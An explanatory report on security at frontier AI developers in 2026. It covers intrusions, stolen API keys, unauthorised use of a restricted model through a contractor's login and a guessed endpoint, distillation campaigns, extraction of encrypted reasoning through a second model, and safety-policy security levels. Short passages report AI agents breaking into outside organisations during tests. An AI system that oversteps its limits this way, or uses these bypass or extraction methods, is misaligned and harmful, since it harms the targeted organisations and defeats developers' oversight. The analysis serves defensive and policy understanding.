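The Slack messages matter most here because Cathedral says they included discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. A denial that covers code and weights does not rule out the exposure of research secrets, and a few messages explaining why a training method failed could save a rival months of work.

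### Which assets were exposed

None of the five cases involved a known loss of weights. Three put research secrets at risk, through OpenAI's messages in 2023, its repository in 2026 and Anthropic's messages a few months later. The DeepSeek and xAI exposures mainly created a risk of unauthorised use, along with the loss of users' data at DeepSeek.

The recent intrusions are evidence that the outer systems were weak, but they don't show that the inner defences would have held. Although Infobae concludes that the defences around the models stopped the intruders, Hacktron's researchers stopped by choice, and Cathedral says it limited itself.

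### Less time to respond

Hacktron's researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae, and took less than 72 hours to get from finding the first flaw to reaching the repository. That budget and timescale are close to those of RAND's OC2 class, opportunistic professionals. RAND's experts had thought such attackers were unlikely to find and use a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack suggests that AI models now supply expertise that attackers once had to hire, though one success by three skilled specialists doesn't prove RAND's estimate wrong.

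The events of 25 July show how little time a defender may have. According to their published timeline, rootxharsh and colleagues controlled the forum server by 06:00 UTC, sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00, and finished their proof by 15:30. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. That is fast for a large company, but a thief moving at the same speed would have had more than seven hours in the repository before the fix, and would not have reported the intrusion to OpenAI.

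AI also shortens the time between the release of a software fix and the first attack on systems that haven't installed it. An attacker can give a model the old and new versions of a program and ask which changes closed a security hole. The forum had been missing libheif's unlabelled security fix for months before Opus 4.8 detected the gap. Better models can later turn old discoveries into new attacks, as Opus 5 did, so a flaw that seemed too difficult to exploit may become urgent to fix when the next model comes out.

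One group can now attack many companies at once, too. In 2025, Anthropic said that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. But attackers can tolerate a low success rate if each attempt takes little effort.

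Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI has AI systems sort almost all of its initial security alerts and search its network for routes an attacker could take, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes. It began strengthening its defences after its own AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said one of its AI tools found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and addressed them in another hour. A large developer would take much longer, because it has to check that repairs don't break anything its staff or customers rely on.

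A developer can't repair a supplier's software. Discourse had a fix ready two days after Hacktron discovered the flaw, which was quick, but a thief needs only hours. Until the fix arrives, the developer can only disconnect the tool, as Anthropic did. A developer can do this quickly only if it knows which data each tool can reach and can manage without the tool for a few days.

Higher rewards may lead researchers to report more flaws before thieves find them. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bounty to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*. The reward for a hypothetical flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click was given as $51,577, about eight times what OpenAI had paid Hacktron. A state could easily pay more for the same flaw, so the change will mainly attract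 researchers who would rather work legally.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Security companies found four of the five cases, and they gain customers from publicity. They look for systems they can reach over the internet and, where possible, test legally. They tend to stop once they have shown that a weakness exists. The public record therefore contains many incidents involving forums, databases and sales tools, but little about what happens when someone spends months trying to reach the weights. Some incidents may also sound worse than they were, because the finder often writes the first account.

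Thefts, by contrast, tend to stay secret. The 2023 intrusion, the only one of the five in which an outsider stole something, became public about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff, and only because two people spoke to reporters. Some victims never notice an intrusion. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and two of them said they had not detected it, according to Fortune (2026).

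Suppose friendly researchers and thieves each break into developers ten times in a year. The researchers publish nine of their break-ins, but only one of the thieves' becomes public. Anyone counting published cases would think that nine in ten intruders are harmless, when the true share is half.

The same bias makes it hard to compare developers. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes and get constant press attention, which gives researchers a reason to test them and reporters a reason to cover the results. A developer that doesn't invite testing may have fewer reported problems despite weaker security.

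## Controlling who may use a model

An outsider can use a frontier model without breaking into the developer's systems. A borrowed login, a stolen key or an account in a false name may be enough to get past the access controls.

### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer wants to use a model to look for flaws in her company's software. The company first proves its identity, perhaps with registration papers and a payment card, and the model's developer opens an account for it. The account comes with an API key, which the engineer's program sends with every request. Each request goes to an endpoint, the network address for a particular model. The developer's servers check whether the account may use that model and count the request towards a usage limit. The model then replies, while monitoring software looks for signs of misuse. If the developer finds any, it revokes the key or closes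 the account.

| Control | How it fails | What a stricter version costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | An applicant uses false papers, or a reseller passes its access on | Slower sign-up, and some honest customers give up |
| Account | Colleagues share a login, or an intruder takes it over | Extra login steps and a separate account for each person |
| API key | Someone copies the key from published code or a hacked server | Customers' programs stop when a key expires |
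| Permitted endpoint | The server accepts any valid account, so only an obscure address protects the model | Staff must keep a list of approved users for each model |
| Usage limit | An attacker spreads requests over many accounts | Large customers run into the limit |
| Monitoring | Each request looks ordinary, or the developer keeps no records | Less privacy, more false alarms and slower replies |
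| Revocation | The attacker opens another account, or the developer can't tell which accounts to close | Honest users lose service |

A company usually proves its identity only once, and every later control relies on that check. A valid key identifies the account to charge but not who sent the request.

This makes stolen keys attractive. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for files that might contain more keys. One group sent complete instructions for an AI agent to break into other computers and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without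 asking a human.

A thief who uses someone else's key also leaves the owner with the bill. If the developer notices the abuse, it bans the owner's account, and the thief moves on to another key. Symantec's count shows that many people are searching for open models, but it doesn't measure how often they gain access to a frontier model.

A developer can make stolen keys less useful by accepting each key only from the customer's own network, or by making it expire after an hour. The first measure locks out staff who are travelling. The second requires customers to build a system that fetches new keys, which a bank can do more easily than a two-person start-up.

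### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Access should be easier to control under a restricted release, because the developer knows every organisation it has let in. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the aim was to give defenders a head start in repairing their software.

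Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. The report relied on one anonymous source, who supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

That person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some models and evaluation software, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The contractor's login was therefore genuine. The group then guessed Mythos's address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. If the account had no permission for Mythos, the failure was at the endpoint. A server that checked each account against a list of those allowed to use Mythos would have refused the request even at the correct address.

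The group had learned about the address format from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. A group called TeamPCP had compromised the tool, which another group, Lapsus$, then used to get into Mercor. The intruders allegedly took about 4 TB of data, including job candidates' personal information. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

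So a fault in a free tool at one supplier helped people find a restricted model through another supplier. But the address format would have been hard to keep secret even without that fault, because everyone who uses one model can see part of the pattern. A list of approved accounts takes little work and would hardly have delayed the launch, so release pressure doesn't explain well why there wasn't one, unless staff overlooked it in a hurry.

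Reports differ on when the access began. Bloomberg's source put it on the day of the announcement, 7 April. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* puts it "just days after" the limited release. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, also dates it to the day of the model's debut but places the debut in February, probably by mistake. The 7 April date has the best support, though it rests on one anonymous source.

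If that date is right, the group used Mythos for at least two weeks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", and has not claimed that its own monitoring found the group first.

The group said it had avoided cybersecurity requests and built simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Software that looks for dangerous requests can't catch someone who makes only harmless ones. An automatic alert whenever an account outside the approved list used the model would have been enough to catch the group.

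Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's systems or affected its own. According to VKTR, the company had not confirmed as of late April how the group got in, whether the group had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's attack capabilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since. It also has not publicly confirmed or denied the source's claim that the group could use several unreleased models besides Mythos.

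The incident shows that getting in through someone with genuine access was practical. The online forum had such a member, and a foreign intelligence service has more ways to recruit a contractor than a group of hobbyists does. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, concluded that China must already have got in if a random online forum could, but this is a guess, because other attackers would also need someone with access.

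Publicity may have made the problem worse. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to gain access to it. By announcing a restricted model early, a developer can impress investors before it has anything to sell, but it also shows curious people what to look for.

### How partners multiply the risk

The risk grows with the number of partners, just as it does with the number of employees who share a secret. If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent with 50 partners, 78 percent with 150 and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* puts the total at about 200.

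The 1 percent figure is invented. The partners are also unlikely to be independent, because many of them use the same cloud services, login systems and contractors. If half of each partner's risk comes from a tool they all use, the chance that an outsider gets in through at least one of 150 partners falls from 78 to about 53 percent. However, the shared tool also creates a 0.5 percent chance that every partner is exposed in the same year.

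The partners' risks also depend on each other, because an attacker who fails at one partner can try the next, and what they learn at one company may help them at another, as the data from Mercor did. This can raise the chance that an attacker gains access above the figure for independent partners.

The number of people with a working login is a better guide to the risk than the number of organisations, because partners differ greatly in size. Lindner thought thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies probably had access to Mythos. The contractor in the April case worked for an evaluator, so a count of Glasswing partners would have left out that route.

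Anthropic could have kept the list to ten companies, but then much of the software that criminals attack would have had to wait for fixes. It could instead have given each partner only a few named logins, which would have slowed the partners' work without excluding any of them.

Vetting is also difficult when the applicant is open about its identity, because the developer still has to judge who might influence the applicant. In 2026, US officials objected to SK Telecom, a South Korean company, having access to Mythos through Glasswing. They objected because of the company's alleged ties to China, not because of anything it had done with the model. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Anthropic cut the company off at the White House's request. SK Telecom denied having such ties, though its parent group has large business interests in China.

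### Switching a model off

Revocation has to be quick to be useful, and precise to avoid shutting out people who did nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and its less powerful, publicly sold version, Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find security flaws.

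Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply and could not separate the foreign nationals from its other users in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer that sells to companies may know which company holds a key but not the nationality of each employee who uses it. Collecting that information in advance would have allowed a narrower shutdown, but it would also have required a nationality check for every user before they could use the product.

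The shutdown was also uneven. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while Enisa, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing. Outlook Business reports that it was unclear how Anthropic chose who kept access.

Anthropic argued that the government was worried about a narrow and disputed way around the safeguards. But the company also said many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, according to *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026).

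### Tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set tiers of access to GPT-6 Astra that differ in what users may do with the model. In September 2026, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. The tiers below come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

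| User | Access to cyber capabilities | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paying customer | Astra refuses advanced cyber requests | Users may trick the model or its filters |
| Organisation in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders | OpenAI plans to loosen the safeguards | OpenAI may approve the wrong applicant, or someone may steal an approved login |
| Member of a small group of testers | Full capabilities | One stolen login exposes everything |

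Only approved users were supposed to reach Mythos Preview, whereas almost any customer can reach Astra, with safeguards that depend on the account. An outsider therefore gains little by guessing Astra's address. But OpenAI relies on filters and trained refusals to hold up against millions of people, some of whom will spend weeks trying to get around them. US officials also worried that users would get around Fable 5's safeguards.

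Tiered access has a large commercial advantage because OpenAI can sell Astra for ordinary programming and research while restricting only its most dangerous skills. It mainly burdens honest defenders who lack approval. For example, a small hospital's only security technician may need the model to test a server, and the request may look exactly like a criminal's.

Approving someone to use a less restricted version of a model doesn't determine how they will use it. Hacktron's researchers had such a version of Claude when they broke into OpenAI. They reported what they found, but an approved user with worse intentions would have had the same help.

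### Distillation under open sale

When a developer sells access to everyone, it can't investigate each customer as it would a Glasswing partner. Some customers may be rivals that want to copy the model through its replies.

A copier first writes prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing a program or solving a geometry problem. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and collects the replies. It then throws out bad replies, for instance by running the code or checking the answer, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. For a prompt x and a reply made of word fragments y₁ to yₜ, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

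−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the fragment the teacher wrote. A fragment the student gave a 90 percent chance adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave a 1 percent chance adds 4.6. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Developers often do this with models they own. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek generated about 800,000 worked solutions with its R1 model in January 2025 and used them to train openly available models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The solutions included false starts and corrections, so the smaller models could learn how to work through a problem as well as the answers.

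Training on another model's reasoning is also getting faster. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct solutions from each of two open models and used other models to shorten the reasoning to between 9 and 21 percent of its original length. Training on the shortened versions was 2 to 7.6 times as fast. A copier still has to obtain the full reasoning first, so the method reduces the computing power needed for training but not the number of requests to the teacher model.

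A copier can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score well. This gives the copier the teacher's judgement of good work, which may be useful even on problems the teacher would have solved differently.

Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, architecture or the methods that produced it. The student learns little about subjects that the prompts left out, and a small student may be unable to learn everything in the replies. Like a stolen model, the student runs without the filters on the developer's servers. It may also lack most of the teacher's trained refusals, because someone copying the model who never asks for help with a weapon collects no examples of the teacher refusing.

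### The reported campaigns

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

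| Who made the accusation | Who was accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a core part of the activity | 16,000 requests in two days, from over 4,000 users |

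Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 80 times as many to MiniMax. DeepSeek had generated more than five times as many solutions with its own R1 as it had exchanges with Claude. It might still have gained a lot from those exchanges, since it allegedly used Claude partly as a judge and partly to write out step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It had linked the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other data sent with the requests, some of which led to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax allegedly moved almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

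These claims are specific, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published a summary rather than the underlying records. The company also has a policy interest, since it supports US limits on chip sales to China and argues in its post that Chinese developers' recent progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges alone can't establish that, because nobody outside the accused companies knows how much of the material went into their models or how much it helped.

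US officials have made similar accusations. In April 2026, a White House memo described industrial-scale copying through tens of thousands of accounts, as ASIS International reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, named six China-based companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the companies had allegedly taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies' support gives the accusations more weight, though some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the same developers.

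At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, each billion tokens would cost $15,000. A well-funded rival trying to copy a model could easily pay that, so higher prices would deter students and start-ups long before they deterred the rival.

### Hidden reasoning

Developers have tried to make copying harder by hiding the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, that someone had been trying to get at this reasoning since early July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July.

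The attempts exploited the way OpenAI passes a model's reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue its work without OpenAI having to store anything. According to OpenAI, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. They hadn't broken the encryption, but were relying on the model's ability to read the reasoning.

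Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". The company didn't say how often they worked, which models the users targeted or how many of those users had links to Moonshot. The count of 16,000 requests therefore doesn't show how much was copied. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot and told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

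The evidence that the weakness exists is stronger than the evidence about who exploited it. In early July, independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They got a weaker model from each company to write out reasoning that a stronger one had produced. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer make the attacks work. OpenAI confirmed that the attack routes they had found were real.

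In October, a related problem became public in compaction, the process by which OpenAI's systems can replace a long conversation with a shorter version. OpenAI's programming guide, *Compaction*, explains that the shorter version includes an encrypted item that carries forward important details and reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports Xint's finding that a flaw in compaction let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. The flaw could have made copying cheaper, but the finding is not evidence that a rival used it. OpenAI had confirmed in September that outside researchers had found weaknesses in compaction, and Xint's may have been among them.

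### The replies and the dispute over theft

In July 2026, Moonshot denied that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot issued the denial before the September accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not responding to their details. The denial also covers less than the accusations do, since Moonshot could have collected replies from Claude or ChatGPT without using them to create K3. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's account, but his article contains no reply. Anthropic's February post includes no response from any of the three companies it accused.

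Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model as intellectual property theft. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies, according to Computer Weekly. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* called these complaints about data theft ironic, because the companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

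Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method in itself. In their view, whether a campaign is wrongful depends on how the copier gets the model's replies and whether it has permission. The case against using false accounts is the clearest, because it doesn't depend on views about training data. Hidden reasoning also resembles an ordinary business secret, since the developer took steps to conceal it.

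The word "theft" fits less well when a rival trains on replies it paid for. The developer still has its model and has been paid, and its main complaint is that the rival broke the terms of service. Developers can reasonably object that the rival is using their product to undercut them. But many writers and artists say the same about AI companies, so a developer that rejects that complaint needs to explain why its own is different.

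### What the defences cost paying users

Usage limits are the simplest defence against copying, but they don't work well because copiers can keep the number of requests per account low. In the two days that OpenAI described, users averaged about four requests each. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot in September averaged fewer than six a day. If the requests were evenly spread, a limit of three per account per day would have stopped fewer than half of them and made the product almost useless for everyone else.

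Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. This produces false alarms. Suppose a service has 5 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90 percent of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. Closing them all would anger many customers, while the copiers could open new accounts the same day. Reviewing the flagged accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 12,000 hours.

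Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, but they would also burden the customers that developers most want to attract. Anthropic said copiers had most often gained access through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks for all three. A student or founder who has to wait a week for approval may choose a rival's model and stay with it.

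A developer with strict checks loses this business, and copiers may turn to a more lenient developer's model. The developer with the best model still has the most reason to pay for strict checks, because that is the model copiers want.

Hiding the reasoning has drawbacks for every user. A programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong file can't read the steps that led to the mistake, and a company in a regulated industry may find it harder to show why it trusted an answer. OpenAI has also added a check that holds back parts of a reply that might reveal the reasoning, which could delay some replies.

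Customers' wish for privacy makes both copying and misuse harder to stop. Many businesses want the developer to keep none of their data. This is one reason for sending the encrypted reasoning back and forth, which created the weakness that copiers tried to exploit. A developer that keeps no records also struggles to recognise a campaign spread over weeks. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to protect privacy and still catch misuse, with a system that combines zero data retention with automatic monitoring. Software can check each request before discarding it, but if it flags one, the developer may have little left to investigate.

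Some access is also outside the developer's direct control. Large cloud companies sell frontier models too, and the reseller networks that Anthropic described spread their requests across these platforms and Anthropic's own. OpenAI said it still had to make sure that models hosted by its partners have the same protections as its own products. Until they do, a copier can use the less protected route. A developer could stop selling through partners in the meantime, but it would lose customers who already keep their data with a cloud company and don't want to move it.

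## Security levels promised and reached

Frontier developers set their own rules for how secure their models must be. These rules are part of a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times and keeps a public record of the changes, so outsiders can see how its security promises changed as its models came closer to the point where those promises would apply.

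### From a capability to a security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that passes a threshold needs a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level has one standard for preventing misuse by users and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.

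| What the model can do | Security standard in version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons | ASL-4 expected |
| Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

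ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop non-state thieves, while ASL-4 would have to stop state-level thieves too. Anthropic had written requirements for ASL-3 but not yet for ASL-4.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. One trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Doubling computing power and making training twice as efficient would produce a fourfold rise. Six months of accumulated improvements in prompting, tools and further training also triggered a full test.

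The company then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as if it had reached one, so uncertainty led to more security. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic was ready to provide it, the company could use a quicker substitute that protected the weights equally well, such as an isolated network. If it could not, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model of equal or greater capability until the standard was in place. The pause was the most burdensome part of the policy for a company under release pressure, so it was the part most likely to make managers start security work early.

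Neither version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy nor the current version has a threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing that risk. It later restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the policy, however, a model's security standard depends on its knowledge of weapons or its ability to do AI research. OpenAI's framework includes cyber capability, and GPT-6 Astra reached its "critical" level.

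### Which thieves ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite the matching number. ASL-3 is meant to make model weights "highly protected against most attackers". It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable skills or backing.

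Anthropic left out these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That reasoning is plausible for weapons, because a state can hire its own weapons scientists. It is less convincing for a state that wants the model for espionage or to help its own AI companies catch up.

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. The policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an earlier list of measures. In October 2024, the company had planned to require approval from several people for access to the weights, grant such access only temporarily, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. It also planned regular sweeps for hidden surveillance equipment, which might find a recorder like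 the one discovered at OpenAI. Anthropic called these plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

The most disputed change came on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect. Until then, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for or controlled by a state, and every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore covers employees who would have to break in to reach the weights but not those who could copy them most easily, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop both.

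The definition is also unclear about who counts as a sophisticated insider. "Systems that process model weights" could mean only the few systems from which someone could copy the weights, or it could mean every machine that runs the model, which would make insiders of perhaps hundreds of technicians at cloud companies. Anthropic requires the standard to apply on partners' machines too, but version 2.2 doesn't make clear which of the partners' staff fall under the definition.

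Anthropic explained the change in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets around the safeguards) than from theft. It argued that the few employees able to steal the model barely affected that risk. For automated AI research, it worried most that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

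The argument about weapons is incomplete because a single employee could put a stolen model online, where thousands of people could use it without safeguards. The number of possible thieves affects how likely a theft is, but not how many people could use the model afterwards. A developer also can't recall a stolen file the way it can fix a jailbreak on its own servers.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard less than three weeks before first having to meet it, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 later that month. In its activation report, Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but couldn't rule it out, and that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". The measures it introduced still hinder sophisticated insiders, since an employee who needs a colleague's approval can't easily copy the weights alone. The change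 may therefore have narrowed Anthropic's claims more than its actual protections.

In October 2024, Anthropic removed a promise to protect models under ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, against distillation, which is copying a model through its outputs. It did so because those models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 requires protection only against theft of the weights, so the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 could have gone on without Anthropic breaching the standard.

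### How the 2026 rewrite changed the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following them on its own. The table compares the older policy with version 3.4, the latest revision (July 2026).

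| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that call for protection against states | Substantial help to a state weapons programme, or dramatically faster AI progress | Replacing the rare experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons, or automating AI research |
| What Anthropic promises at that point | ASL-4 for faster AI progress, and probably for weapons | For weapons, protections at least as strong as ASL-3; for AI research, security projects and close internal monitoring |
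| What it recommends to the industry | The same safeguards | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers |
| If safeguards are late | For ASL-3, equivalent temporary measures, or else deletion of the weights; no training of comparable models | A compulsory delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Who approves the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on risks that other developers create anyway |

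One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the rewrite was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

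Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It argued that one company might not be able to reach the highest security levels alone. It could have solved that problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

To support the last point, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But the level Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly SL4. RAND's judgement is a good reason for a company not to promise to reach SL5 on its own, but a weaker reason not to set a date for SL4.

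The industry recommendations are stricter than ASL-3 about insiders. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the highest access, including the chief executive, could do little to cause a catastrophe. This exceeds SL3 and covers the people version 2.2 excluded nine months earlier.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains clauses that make some of Anthropic's duties depend on what rival developers do. Most of these clauses apply only once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the threshold for automating AI research.

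| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
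| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one cannot show that its risks are contained | No compulsory delay |

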